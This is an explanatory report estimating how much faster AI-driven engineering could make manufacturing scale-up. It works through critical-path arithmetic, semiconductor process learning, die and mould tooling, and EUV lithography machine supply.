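# How much superhuman engineering could compress manufacturing scale-up

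## What has to happen between a working design and mass production?

Scale-up starts when someone has a working device and ends when a factory makes it in the planned numbers and at the planned quality. For a complex product this usually takes years. Engineers spend much of that time adapting the design, planning the factory and working out why parts come out wrong. Superhuman engineering means engineering and planning by AI that is faster and better than the best human teams. How much it could shorten the process depends partly on how much of scale-up is engineering. This matters for AI forecasts that depend on how soon AI systems could build robots, chips and power plants in large numbers.

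### One motor from prototype to production

An electric motor that Mercedes-Benz now makes in Berlin shows the stages. In this axial flux motor, the magnetic flux runs parallel to the shaft instead of across it, so the motor can be a disc eight or nine centimetres thick. YASA, a company that grew out of Oxford University, built the prototype. Mercedes-Benz bought YASA in the summer of 2021 and announced that November that it would make the motors at its existing Berlin plant, according to Automotive Fleet's *Mercedes-Benz to Manufacture Axial-flux Electric Motors in Berlin* (2021). Large-scale production began in June 2026, four years and seven months after the announcement, according to electrive's *Mercedes-Benz begins axial flux motor production in Berlin* (2026). The company had planned a 2025 launch for the car platform that carries the motor, according to WBCSD's *Mercedes-Benz prepares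 to go all-electric*, though the delay may owe as much to the car as to the motor.

A prototype shows whether a device can work at all. In 2025 a YASA prototype motor weighing 12.7 kg reached a short-term peak of 750 kW, according to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *YASA industrialises axial flux motor production under Mercedes-Benz*. That result doesn't show that a factory can make ten thousand such motors, because whoever builds a prototype can pick the best of several magnets, bend a wire again if it creases, and adjust the assembly until it runs. The Exoatmospheric Kill Vehicle, a US interceptor for ballistic missile warheads, went into production while still being built much like a prototype. *DOD Can Achieve Better Outcomes* (2010), a study of weapons manufacturing by the US Government Accountability Office, reports that engineers built the early lots by hand and that the vehicles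 differed from one another, which made later refurbishment harder.

The number of steps adds to the difficulty. Mercedes-Benz counts 98 steps in producing its motor, 65 of them new to the company and 35 new worldwide. Suppose that each step goes right 99% of the time, faults are independent and nobody repairs faulty units. Then the yield, or share of motors that work, is about 37% (0.99^98). At 99.9% per step, it is about 91%. Someone building a single prototype at 99% per step would encounter about one fault and fix it by hand.

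The next step is design for manufacture, in which engineers change the product so that machines can make it repeatedly at an acceptable cost. They learn which features are hard to make, and sometimes keep one anyway. The Berlin motor uses rectangular copper wire because more copper fits into the same space than with round wire. The wire has to go round tight bends at high speed without creasing, thinning or damaging its insulation, so Mercedes-Benz and its partners had to develop a special process. GE Healthcare considered producibility even earlier, when it was looking for a new scintillator, the material in a CT scanner that turns X-rays into visible light. GAO reports that the company tested thousands of alternatives and judged them on whether it could make them in quantity as well as on their optical properties.

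Tooling means the moulds, dies, fixtures and programs that a firm makes to produce one particular design. At the tooling stage, the firm finds out how real material behaves. A die that looks right on screen may press a part that springs back by a tenth of a millimetre, and a toolmaker then has to recut the die.

A pilot line is a small production line that brings the tools and the process together so that process problems can be found and fixed. GE Healthcare had already shown in the laboratory that its material could have the right properties, and it used its first pilot plant to find out whether yield and quality would hold in larger amounts. A larger pilot plant followed, and then the full-scale factory, which was ready 18 months before the product launch. The US Department of Defense rates manufacturing readiness on a ten-level scale, on which the ability to make a technology in a laboratory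 is level 4 and a proven pilot line is level 8. Level 8 also requires a stable supply chain and enough material for the first, slow production.

Mass production also needs a building. Mercedes-Benz fitted seven production lines into three halls of a plant it already had. A factory on a new site would first have needed land, foundations and a power connection. A firm learns little about the product from construction, but a good deal from commissioning, which means installing, adjusting and testing equipment until a plant can produce. In the final assembly of the Berlin motor, a machine has to place the stator, the fixed part with the coils, between two rotors full of magnets. Forces of up to 9 kN, about the weight of 900 kg, act on the parts, and the stator has to stay within 0.1 mm of the magnetic centre plane. A control algorithm corrects its position during the last half second. Engineers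 can simulate such a station, but its sensors, bearings and magnets all deviate a little from the model, and the team has to measure those deviations on the machine itself.

The next step is qualification, the tests that show that a product or process is reliable enough to sell or use. *Tools of product quality planning in the production part approval process* (Rudolf and Roszak, 2022) lists 18 items of evidence for the procedure common among car suppliers, including sample parts from a production run. The run normally lasts one to eight hours and produces at least 300 consecutive parts. If one part in a hundred is bad, 300 parts will include at least one bad one about 95% of the time, whereas a single prototype would have a 1% chance of exposing the fault. Getting tools, machines and materials ready for a run that counts takes far longer than the run itself.

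Ramp-up is the last part of scale-up, from a line's first product to its planned output and quality. *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2004) describes the work as closing the many gaps between the process in the written recipe and the process as it runs at large volume. *Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up* models a trade-off in which experiments on the line raise yield later but take capacity away from production now. Delays are common at this stage. More than half of the US weapon programmes in production at the time of the GAO study had been delayed after the decision to start producing. The Berlin line had not yet begun its ramp-up in June 2026, so the four years and seven months understate its full scale-up time.

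### Where the time goes

Each of these stages includes four kinds of time. Engineering and decisions include drawing, simulating, diagnosing faults and waiting for a manager to choose. Physical work includes cutting steel, pouring concrete and running test parts. Queues arise when a supplier has other customers to serve first, and a machine's lead time, from order to delivery, often includes such a wait. Permits and contracts take time because another party has to agree. Converting the Berlin plant, for instance, involved an agreement with the works council, which represents the staff, on retraining and how jobs would change, Automotive Fleet reported.

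The boundaries between the four kinds of time are blurry. A learning cycle, for example, is one round of making something, measuring it, finding the cause of a fault and changing the process. Making and measuring are physical work, but finding the cause is engineering. The company's announcements and the trade reports on the Berlin motor give dates and step counts but do not divide the 55 months among the four kinds of time, so any split would be a guess.

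Even a perfect split would be misleading if it added up all the hours, because many tasks run at the same time. The critical path, the chain of dependent steps with the longest total duration, sets how long a project takes. *Best Practice 6*, from GAO's scheduling guidance, gives the example of a house interior. Flooring takes six working days, then kitchen cabinets take two and plumbing fixtures three, so the job takes at least eleven. The laundry room cabinets take one day and can be installed alongside the kitchen's. Installing them in half the time wouldn't finish the house any sooner, but losing a day in the kitchen would delay the whole house by a day. Similarly, redesigning a motor's coils faster saves no calendar time if the team would have spent those weeks waiting for the winding machine anyway.

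### The speed-up formula

Let p be the share of the critical path that is engineering and decisions, and let s be how many times faster that part gets. The rest keeps its old length. The whole programme then speeds up by a factor of

1/((1−p) + p/s).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much extra processors speed up a program. In an illustrative 36-month programme with p = 0.4, engineering accounts for 14.4 months and everything else for 21.6.

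| Speed of engineering (s) | Engineering, months | Everything else, months | Total, months | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (as now) | 14.4 | 21.6 | 36.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 21.6 | 28.8 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 21.6 | 23.0 | 1.56 |
| Instant | 0 | 21.6 | 21.6 | 1.67 |

Most of the time saved comes from the first tenfold increase in engineering speed. Going from there to instant engineering saves only about six more weeks. The value of p matters much more than any speedup beyond tenfold. With p = 0.7, instant engineering would leave 10.8 months instead of 21.6.

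Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies the same formula to commercial aviation. If AI can address perhaps 30% of the bottleneck, even perfect AI gives a speed-up of about 1.4 times. Duraisamy calls the analysis simplistic and allows that some effects may compound, but rules out a tenfold speed-up under any circumstances. That conclusion is stronger than the formula supports. The 30% is a rough guess, and the remaining 70% includes retraining pilots and replacing whole fleets, which mostly happen after an aircraft enters production. More importantly, the calculation assumes that AI cannot shorten that 70%.

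### What the formula leaves out

Better engineering can change the physical work, the queues and even the permits that a programme needs. It can shorten scale-up through four channels, of which the formula counts only the first:

1. faster engineering;
2. fewer physical steps;
3. physical steps in parallel;
4. a design that avoids a slow step.

Honeywell Aerospace already makes modest use of the second channel. Its engineers had noticed that early design decisions caused many production problems, and that it was too late to fix them efficiently once a product reached full development. So they built models that predict the yield of a proposed design before any hardware exists, according to GAO. These models rely on the known performance of established processes, and no such data existed for the 35 steps of the Berlin motor that were new worldwide.

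Parallel work takes more money and equipment. A firm can build three pilot lines and try three wire-bending settings at once, but a trial that depends on another's result still has to wait for it. Avoiding a slow step usually involves a tradeoff too. Mercedes-Benz could have avoided the new bending process by using round wire, but the motor would have held less copper and so produced less power from the same space. Using an existing plant instead of a greenfield site involves a similar tradeoff.

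Some invented numbers illustrate how much these channels could matter. Suppose that the 21.6 months in the example consist of 13 months of physical work, 5 of queues and 3.6 of permits and contracts. Better models make three one-month trials unnecessary. A second pilot line lets the firm overlap another four months of tests. Redesigning a part removes the need for a die that the programme would have waited five months for. Together, these changes cut the total to 9.6 months and raise the overall speed-up from 1.67 to 3.75.

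Simple subtraction of this kind overstates the gain because the critical path moves. GAO points out that activities that were not critical may become so when others finish early. If the winding machine takes 12 months to arrive even when ordered on the first day, the programme takes at least 12 months, and some of the time saved elsewhere does not shorten it.

Engineering improvements can also delay production if they come late. Car suppliers have to resubmit evidence for approval when the design, the process or the place of production changes, according to Rudolf and Roszak. In a US programme to upgrade the H-1 helicopter, production began before operational testing was complete, and constant change orders were among the problems that delayed the work. GE Aviation instead improved its process for making turbine blades on a pilot line until it was satisfied, then took the line apart and set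 it up in the factory with no variations allowed. An AI system that found a better process every week would still have to decide when to stop making changes.

### Superhuman engineering with and without robots

Superhuman engineering has two levels, depending on whether AI systems have capable robots. Without them, AI systems design the product and the factory, diagnose faults, place orders and control machines that already run on software, while people install, wire and repair equipment. If capable robots are available, AI systems can also direct them to do the manual work of skilled builders, fitters and technicians in places not set up for robots. Ordinary industrial robots, which repeat a task at a fixed station, do not count as capable here.

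Robots could shorten the physical work by speeding up manual labour. Let q be the share of the critical path that is manual labour, and r the factor by which robots speed it up. The formula becomes 1/((1−p−q) + p/s + q/r). If 9 of the 13 months of physical work in the example are manual labour, q is 0.25. Robots that do this labour three times as fast, by working at night and in larger numbers, cut those 9 months to 3. Together with instant engineering, and before any use of the other three channels, that shortens the programme to 15.6 months, a speed-up of 2.3 against 1.67 without robots. The other four months of physical work may contain time floors, minimum durations that neither better planning nor robots can shorten, such as the time concrete takes to harden.

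The boldest growth forecasts depend on the level that includes robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. But capable robots are a new product, and their production has to be scaled up first. People would still do most of the manual work for the earliest robot factories.

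## How much trial and error can better process models remove?

Much of the time on a pilot line and in ramp-up goes into finding settings that work and tracing faults. A model that predicted the right settings would save that time. Chip-making is a good place to see how far such models have come, because its learning cycles are long and expensive and several firms have published measurements. It is also an extreme case, because a trial that runs through a whole fab (a chip factory) can take three months, while a press shop can stamp and measure a trial car part within a day or so.

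### How engineers bring a process under control

A fab makes chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon that can each hold hundreds of chips. *Noise and Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Bohn, 1995) reports that the process has several hundred steps, and that the result depends on about 1,000 variables that engineers can control and about as many in the surroundings. A parameter is a single setting, such as the pressure in a chamber, and a recipe is the full set of parameters for a step. The process window is the range of settings within which the step produces good parts.

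The range of recipes that work can be very small. In plasma etching, an electrically charged gas makes holes in a layer on the wafer. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) simulated the etching of one deep hole, using recipes with 11 parameters. A recipe passed only if six measurements were all on target, including the hole's width at the top and at its widest point. A random recipe had about a one in 33,000 chance of passing.

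Parameters also interact. Fluorocarbon gas protects the walls of the hole but can clog its top, and the right amount depends on how much oxygen flows in. Steps interact too, so a change in one layer may cause a fault that only appears twenty layers later. Results also vary when nobody has changed the recipe. Bohn lists stray particles, machine wear, maintenance and operators' adjustments among the sources of this noise.

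*Accelerated Learning by Experimentation* (Bohn and Lapré, 2011) describes how engineers usually find and fix the root cause of defective parts. They first find which step causes the fault, then test explanations of how it arises. They try possible remedies, check them for side effects, and finally run a series of experiments to find the best settings. Each stage needs results from the one before.

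### Learning cycles and their arithmetic

*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes rising yields to deliberate work on yields and costs instead of production volume. The gains can be large. Bohn cites a product whose overall yield rose 14-fold in the two years from its earliest trial production. But after the first year, most single improvements add only 0.5 to 3%. At 3% each, doubling the yield takes about 23 successful changes.

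Suppose a new process needs eight rounds of trial and error, one after another, and each takes 90 days in the fab and 30 days of analysis. The total is 8 × (90 + 30) = 960 days. Instant analysis would cut this to 720 days, a speed-up of only 1.33 times. If better models also halved the number of rounds, the total would fall to 360 days. When analysis still takes 30 days, avoiding a round saves 120 days, four times as much as analysing it instantly.

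The 90 days are not all processing. Kalir and Rozen (2018), in *Optimizing Starts for Capacity, Velocity, and Output during the Ramp-Up Period*, give a formula for wafer cycle time, the time a wafer takes to get through the fab. In their example, which uses a variability figure from a real Intel fab, the cycle time in weeks is

8 + 0.96 × ρ/(1−ρ),

where ρ is the load on the busiest group of machines as a share of its capacity. The eight weeks are processing and the rest is queues. At 80% load a wafer takes about 12 weeks, and at 95% about 26. A 90-day cycle corresponds to a load of about 84%.

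So a planner could speed up learning by starting fewer wafers. Cutting load from 95% to 80% would save about 100 days per round, more than three times the analysis time in the example. This might not reduce output. Kalir and Rozen find that starting wafers at 80% of capacity during ramp-up gives the highest output over the first year, because the wafers come out sooner. Their model leaves out yield improvements from faster learning, which would be a further gain. They expect managers to find the advice hard to accept, and an AI planner might find it easier to follow.

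Fabs also process urgent batches, known as hot lots, ahead of others at every step. Bohn and Lapré estimate that this cuts the time an urgent batch takes by roughly half, but it delays all the other batches, and a round still generally takes more than a month.

### Parallel pilot lines

If a fault has 12 possible causes and each test takes 90 days, one pilot line testing them one at a time would need 1,080 days, while 12 lines would need 90. Real fabs already overlap many tests on a single line, because batches follow one another through the machines. Bohn and Lapré estimate that one fab could have 50 experiments in progress at once, so extra lines save less time than this comparison suggests.

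Rounds that depend on each other are harder to shorten. The team must know the cause before it can design a remedy, and must have a remedy before it can look for side effects. With three such rounds, the work takes 270 days no matter how many lines the team has.

Engineers can partly avoid this by guessing ahead. If each of the 12 causes has five plausible remedies, they can run all 60 combinations at once and skip a round. This may justify the extra expense, since a percentage point of yield can be worth millions of dollars a month. But the number of combinations multiplies with every round. Covering eight rounds with five options each would take 390,625 trials, against 40 if the team waits for each result. A team can also only try remedies it has thought of. Superhuman engineering would shorten and improve the list of guesses, which might let a firm skip a round or two but is unlikely to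 let it skip seven of the eight.

### Short-loop tests

A short-loop test runs only the process steps needed to answer a question. Bohn and Lapré give the example of a suspected fault in layer 10 of a 30-layer chip, where each layer takes two days. A trial that ran from blank wafers to finished chips would take 60 days. Engineers can save 18 days by taking a normal batch that has finished layer 9 and giving half the wafers the new treatment. If they then measure the effect directly after layer 10, they have an answer within a few days instead of 42.

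In the example above, four rounds of 90 days each remained after instant analysis and better models. If two of them can be short loops of five days each, the total falls from 360 to 190 days.

The difficulty is finding something to measure in layer 10 that predicts how the finished chip will perform, which requires a good understanding of the fault. Most chip designs include small test structures for such measurements. Engineers also have to be confident that the change will not upset a later step. The team still checks the first full batches made with the new method, and revises its model if the results differ from those of the short loop. Short loops are risky where steps interact strongly. Bohn and Lapré cite Bekaert, a Belgian steel-wire maker whose four main production stages affected one another so much that trials of a single stage could mislead.

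Better process models could therefore save a lot of time just by predicting which early measurement can be used in place of the final result, even if they couldn't predict the whole process.

### Noise and the cost of experiments

Engineers learn nothing from some rounds of trial and error because noise hides the effect of the change they are testing. Bohn used yields of individual wafers from five chip plants to simulate a standard test, in which 12 wafers get a new treatment and 12 from the same batch get the old one. The engineer adopts whichever treatment does better. An engineer who chose by coin toss would miss a real improvement half the time.

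| Plant and age of product | Typical variation between wafers in a batch | Chance of missing a 3% gain | Batches needed to find a 1% gain reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 3.5 years | 9% | 18.5% | 41 |
| A, 1.5 years | 20% | 36% | 148 |
| C, 1 year | 32% | 40% | 444 |
| B, unknown | 39% | 40.5% | 630 |

"Reliably" here means with a 90% chance. If a fab starts 20 batches of a product a week, 148 batches are about seven weeks of production. The data are more than 30 years old, and noise levels in today's fabs may be quite different. But the number of batches needed still rises roughly with the square of the noise, so a fab that halves its noise needs about a quarter as many. Noise tends to be worst early in ramp-up, when there is most to learn.

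Parallel lines help here because repeated tests can run at the same time. Four lines could start all 148 batches in under two weeks. Differences between the lines would matter little as long as each batch contained both treatments. Bohn also recommends measuring the suspected cause directly instead of the final yield, and using records of normal production. These records cost almost nothing, and AI systems could search them thoroughly. But they cannot show the effect of a setting that nobody has tried, and the effects of two variables that always move together remain hard to separate.

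Experiments also take capacity from production. In *Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up*, Terwiesch and Bohn (2001) work out how a firm should divide its capacity between the two over time. According to Bohn and Lapré's account of the result, the best policy under some conditions is to run only experiments at first, selling nothing, and then to stop experimenting and only produce. Early learning is worth more because every later unit benefits from it. In practice, fabs begin with experiments alone, then cut them to a quota of perhaps 5% of capacity, and stop them near the end of the product's life. An AI system that learned more from each trial could probably end the experiment-only phase sooner, but it would still need the machines until then.

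### Engineers against algorithms in 2023

Kanarik and colleagues at Lam Research, which makes chipmaking equipment, turned the etching problem into a game. A player submitted a batch of one or more recipes and received the six measurements and a picture of the hole. Each recipe cost $1,000 for the wafer and the measurements, and each batch cost another $1,000 for running the machine. The player who met the target at the lowest cost won.

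Six process engineers with doctorates took part, three with more than seven years' experience and three with less than one. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the juniors to make the same progress, and the best senior engineer met the target for $105,000. All the engineers improved quickly at first, then struggled to get all six measurements right at once.

They competed against three versions of Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results so far, including how uncertain it is about untested settings, and uses it to choose the next experiment. The algorithms had no information about plasma physics. Each began with 32 random recipes and then tried one at a time. They beat the best engineer's cost in 13 of 300 attempts. The team let one attempt continue past that cost, and it reached the target at $739,000.

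The researchers then let the best engineer start and an algorithm finish. When the algorithm took over very early, the combination usually cost more than the engineer alone. At the best handover point, the strongest algorithm brought the median cost down to $52,000. With later handovers, the cost rose again because the engineer had spent too much on fine-tuning.

The winning combination of engineer and algorithm halved the cost, but it may not have halved the time. The engineers averaged four recipes per batch, which cost $5,000, so $105,000 paid for about 21 rounds. The algorithm's single-recipe batches cost $2,000, so the combination's $52,000 paid for between 10 and 26 rounds, depending on how much of it the engineer had spent. Richard Gottscho, one of the researchers, claims in the abstract of a talk, *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development*, that the approach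 can reach targets "dramatically faster", but the game did not measure time. An algorithm that proposed several recipes per round might have supported the claim better.

The algorithms failed because they lacked knowledge that the engineers had, some of it unwritten. A player with a perfect model of the simulator would have needed only one recipe, at a cost of $2,000, so the results don't show a limit on what AI can do.

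### What researchers have shown since

Several groups have tried to supply the missing knowledge. In *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond*, Gu, Ying and colleagues (2025) train a small neural network to predict the recipe that will produce a desired hole. They train it on an emulator, a fast imitation of the etching machine, then correct it against the machine model itself. They report reaching etching targets in five iterations, fewer than Bayesian optimization or human experts needed. But the five iterations don't include collecting the emulator's training data, and the algorithms of 2023 had no such data to start from.

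Language models can apply knowledge from manuals and textbooks. *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models* (2026) tests whether they can tune atomic layer deposition, which builds up a film one layer of atoms at a time. *VPEvolve* (2026) applies an agent to lithography, the printing of circuit patterns with light. The printed pattern never quite matches the mask, so engineers write rules for distorting the mask to compensate. The agent reads process manuals, examines the errors and edits the rules. The deposition test used a simulated reactor and the lithography agent gets its feedback from commercial software, so neither shows how many real wafers a language model could save.

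The best measurement from real equipment comes from laser dicing, a step near the end of chip-making in which a laser cuts the wafer into separate chips. An expert often needs two to four weeks to find a recipe for a new product. Leeftink, Doll and colleagues (2025) had an algorithm choose 11 parameters for three successive laser passes on an industrial machine, using both bare silicon and product wafers (*Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing*). The algorithm relied on quick optical checks at first, and only later used a slow test that bends chips until they break. A technician could operate the machine throughout.

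On product wafers, Leeftink and colleagues report that the algorithm's recipe raised production speed by 34% over the expert's, with chips of similar strength. They also found that an expert could make the algorithm's recipe even faster. In the 2023 game, the human did best at the start and the algorithm at the end, so how best to divide the work seems to depend on the task. A faster recipe raises output once production has started, but it does not by itself make production start sooner. The clearer benefit for scale-up is that a technician could run the search, which helps where experts are scarce.

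Laboratories report much larger savings. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) defines a self-driving laboratory as one in which an algorithm chooses experiments, automated equipment runs them, and the results guide the next choice. This works with fixed machines, without capable robots. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes a catalyst search that took 5 weeks instead of the estimated 60 for conventional work. The equipment could test 30 catalysts in two hours, so each round was short. The team was looking for a material that performs well in a test cell, and a manufacturer would still have to make it in quantity with consistent properties.

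*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how much these laboratories improve on the results of a reference strategy, and found that the improvement varied more than a hundredfold between studies. It was consistently greatest at 10 to 20 experiments per parameter. For the 11 parameters of the laser or the etching game, that would be 110 to 220 experiments, which is practical if each takes minutes but very slow if each takes weeks and depends on the last.

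Delays outside the experiment also reduce the gain. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) cites a protein engineering project that took six months, including shipping delays, compared with six to twelve months for conventional work. The project's researchers thought better planning could cut this to two months, and continuous operation to one or two weeks.

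A digital twin is a software model of a particular machine or production line, kept up to date with measurements from it. Vendors promote such models as a way to test changes before touching the line. Models are also used for process control, in which software monitors sensor data and corrects the machine when it drifts. *EPreNet*, a paper on predicting the shapes of etched holes, lists such monitoring among the main uses of deep learning in chip-making. Good control reduces noise, which by Bohn's figures would make every later experiment more informative. But a firm that wanted to show that a digital twin shortens ramp-up would have to compare similar lines with and without one, and count the months spent building the twin. None of the studies above does this for a whole ramp-up. Lam and ASMPT, the maker of the laser machine, also have products to sell, although Lam's researchers did publish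 a result in which the algorithms alone did worse than an expert.

### Where simulation still fails

One reason is that accurate models are hard to build or run. *Advancements and challenges in inverse lithography technology*, a review of AI methods, contrasts two kinds of model for the light-sensitive coating on a wafer and for etching. Detailed physical models are slow to compute or require a deep understanding of the process. Simpler models run quickly, but engineers have to fit them to experimental data. Faster computers and better algorithms should make the detailed models quicker to compute, and superhuman engineering could do this work without experiments on wafers.

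The data are harder to get. A wafer test costs more than $1,000, so engineers typically try about a hundred recipes out of trillions of possible ones. Kanarik and colleagues note that complicated interactions between parameters matter more close to the target. A general model is therefore least reliable where the tolerances are tightest, and engineers need new measurements there even if they have plenty from elsewhere. Leeftink and colleagues had no accurate simulator for laser cutting.

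Models also leave things out. A simulated chamber has a worn seal or contaminated gas line only if somebody has added one. Bekaert's engineers sometimes applied findings from a central laboratory to its factories. On average this slowed the factories' learning, because the laboratory's small-scale equipment was too different from the real lines. The company moved most of its experiments to a special line inside its home factory.

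A superhuman engineer would presumably notice such differences sooner and know which measurements would settle them. It could also learn from thousands of machines at once if their owners shared the data, which would help most with new copies of familiar equipment. If a process is new worldwide, like some steps of the Berlin motor, the first useful data have to come from the first machine. Even if the first recipe is right, confirming that requires running it from beginning to end, which takes eight weeks in an empty fab in Kalir and Rozen's example.

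## How much faster could tooling and production equipment be made?

A factory needs tooling and machines before it can run any trial. For a car panel, the main tool is a stamping die, a set of heavy metal forms that a press closes on a flat sheet to shape it. For a plastic housing, it is an injection mould, a hollow metal block that a machine fills with molten plastic. Each tool usually makes only one type of part, so a new product can need hundreds of tools. Presses, milling machines and lithography machines can make many different products, but a factory may have to wait a year or more for a new machine.

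### How toolmakers make a die or a mould

Work on a car panel's die starts with the forming surface, which differs from the finished panel's shape to allow for springback and uneven stretching. AutoForm, which sells die-design software, put this step at one to two weeks for a large panel in a conventional CAD system. Engineers then design the body of the die and write programs for the milling machines. Physical work then begins with a pattern and a casting, according to *How to Effectively Shorten the Mold Manufacturing Cycle*. Milling machines cut the casting to shape, and toolmakers fit the halves to each other by hand.

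In tryout, toolmakers press a panel, measure it, recut the die where the panel is wrong, and repeat. *Integrating 3D Non-Contact Measurement in the Die Tryout Business Process* (Hammett, Geddes and Guzman, 2008) cites earlier studies in which medium to complex parts took five to nine rounds over nine to 14 weeks, or a little under two weeks per round. The Fabricator's *Launching new cars sooner* gives two to four weeks per round and quotes a General Motors manager who counted 113 tryouts on one job. Part of the gap may arise because firms differ in what they count as a round.

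For an injection mould, the customer first approves the design, including where the plastic enters and where the two halves meet, which are hard to change later. The toolmaker then needs two to 16 weeks to produce the first sample parts, according to Mack, a plastics moulder. ZetarMold, a mould maker, puts the total at four to 12 weeks, with 60–70% of it spent making the mould and five to ten working days on sampling and approval. If the samples are wrong, the toolmaker must remove the mould from the press and machine it again. Hardened steel is difficult to modify, and even minor changes can add weeks, according to Xcentric Mold.

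| Step | Kind of work | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a large die's forming surface | Engineering | 1–2 weeks |
| Casting, milling and fitting the die | Machining and manual work | Weeks to months |
| Die tryout and correction | Trial and machining, with engineering between rounds | 9–14 weeks |
| Making a mould, up to first samples | Mostly machining | 2–16 weeks |
| Mould sampling and approval | Trial | 1–2 weeks |
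| Correcting a hardened mould | Machining and transport | Up to several weeks |

Faster design alone would therefore save little. For a ten-week mould project, ZetarMold's breakdown implies about 6.5 weeks for making the mould and 1.5 for sampling, which leaves two for design and everything else. Even instant design would make the project at most 1.25 times as fast. Most of the saving would have to come from cutting metal faster or correcting the mould less often.

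### Fewer rounds of correction

Simulation has already removed some of the corrections. Before simulation, toolmakers joked that they were designing the dies in the press, according to The Fabricator's *Three tips for reducing die tryout time in stamping*. Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Digital modelling for stamping* (2007) credits digital die tools with cutting the time for tryout and engineering changes by 50–60%, though AutoForm, which hosts the article, benefits from the claim. A year later, Hammett and colleagues found that simulation had improved tryout but that manufacturers still could not make medium to complex parts without recutting dies.

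To improve measurement, the researchers scanned the whole surface of a cowl panel, which sits below the windscreen, and used the scan to calculate a correction for the die. The panel needed one round of rework. At the usual pace, needing one round instead of five to nine would save about seven to 12 weeks.

Some of the avoidable rounds of recutting correct errors that don't affect the finished car body. In the survey by Hammett and colleagues, manufacturers said that over 90% of their parts were approved only after a tolerance or target dimension was changed. Thin panels bend, so clamping and welding can pull a slightly wrong one into place. The researchers therefore recommend assembling the parts early, either physically or on a computer, to see which errors affect the car body. A superhuman engineer could probably predict this before the first recut. But scanning and simulation have spread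 since 2008, so toolmakers probably already avoid some of these rounds.

Engineers can also waste time on parts that nobody can make as drawn. The Fabricator describes a typical case in which a die shop recommends larger radii and the customer refuses. By the time the customer gives in, engineering has used up 65% of the time for designing and building the die, and the die is six weeks late. An AI system could show at the start why the design would fail, but this would help only if the customer believed it.

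### Other ways to get tools sooner

AI systems could write milling programs in minutes, and existing machines could run them, so this wouldn't require capable robots. Faster programming doesn't shorten the cutting itself. Better cutter paths can, but pushing a cutter harder wears it out faster and bends it slightly, which reduces accuracy. If programming takes one of the 6.5 weeks in the mould example and better paths shorten the other 5.5 by a fifth, the project would take about eight weeks instead of ten.

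Temporary tools save more time. Aluminium is easier to cut than hardened steel, and ZetarMold says that using it cuts the time to build a mould by 40–50%. WunderMold, another mould maker, gives two to four weeks for quick aluminium or prototype tools and six weeks or more for production tools. Aluminium wears faster, so a firm that plans to make millions of parts will usually need a steel mould as well. It can make samples, and perhaps the first products, on the aluminium mould while the toolmaker cuts the steel one. Errors found this early are cheaper to fix. But moving production to the steel mould may mean repeating part of the qualification.

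A 3D-printed plastic mould can be ready within a day or so. It may last for only tens or hundreds of parts, and because plastic conducts heat poorly, each part takes longer to cool. Slow cooling also changes how much the part shrinks and how strong it is. Such moulds are useful for checking whether parts fit together, but tests on those parts are a less reliable guide to how parts from a steel mould will perform.

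Printed sand has fewer drawbacks. A foundry pours metal into sand moulds, with sand cores inside them to form cavities such as the cooling channels in a motor housing. It normally needs a pattern for the mould and a box for shaping the cores, but a printer makes the mould and cores directly from the design file. Tool life doesn't matter because the foundry breaks up the sand after each casting anyway. Each casting costs more, which a firm might accept for the first few hundred housings but not for a million.

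Robots can also form sheet metal without a die, by pushing a blunt tool along a programmed path until the sheet takes the right shape. The method is slow, and springback makes tight tolerances hard to hold. If a robot cell took an hour per panel, it could make at most 8,760 panels a year. A press making ten a minute would produce that many in under 15 hours. A firm that wanted 100,000 panels a year would need 12 such cells for each type of panel. That might make sense as a stopgap if robots were cheap and production would otherwise have to wait for the die.

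Finally, engineers can design products that need fewer special tools, for example by using the same part on the left and right or bending a bracket on a standard machine. The Fabricator's *Accelerating diemaking* suggests building the dies themselves partly from modular components. Removing tools from a design saves no time if the slowest one remains, but it lowers the risk of delay. If each tool independently has a 90% chance of arriving on time, the chance that they all do is 12% with 20 tools and 59% with five. Designing for fewer tools usually means compromising on shape, weight or cost.

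### Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines

Toolmakers need milling machines, and milling machines need precise spindles, guides and screws from specialised suppliers. Many kinds of production equipment depend on such suppliers. Robots, for example, need precision gearboxes. The best-documented case of this dependence is the supply of lithography machines to fabs.

Making the most advanced chips requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. Nearly all of these are low-NA machines. ASML also makes a newer High-NA type that can print finer patterns, but it booked sales of only four in 2025, according to its *Strategic report*.

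In April 2026, ASML (2026) expected to make at least 60 low-NA machines that year and at least 80 in 2027 if demand held up. In July, ASML (2026) raised its 2026 target to about 65 and planned 30% more for 2027, with a possible further 30% in 2028. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) gives the 2025 figure and calculates the later ones.

| Year | Low-NA EUV machines | Status |
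|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 44 | Shipped |
| 2026 | about 65 | Expected |
| 2027 | about 85 | Planned |
| 2028 | about 110 | Under investigation |

If ASML achieves all this, output will grow by about 36% a year and double roughly every 2.3 years. In October it said that even this would not meet demand in 2027 and 2028, and that it was looking for more ways to expand.

Some of the growth comes from faster assembly. An EUV machine used to spend about 22 weeks in ASML's clean rooms before shipping, and the company is trying to cut this to 15 or 16, according to TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. It is dropping some tests, giving production the clean-room space that research had used, and removing bottlenecks at suppliers. These are engineering and planning decisions, so superhuman engineering might save more time in similar ways without robots. However, testing less before shipping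 risks moving faults to the customer's fab, where they are harder to fix. After shipping, ASML's teams install and adjust the machine in the fab, which typically takes further months. Capable robots could help with both assembly and installation.

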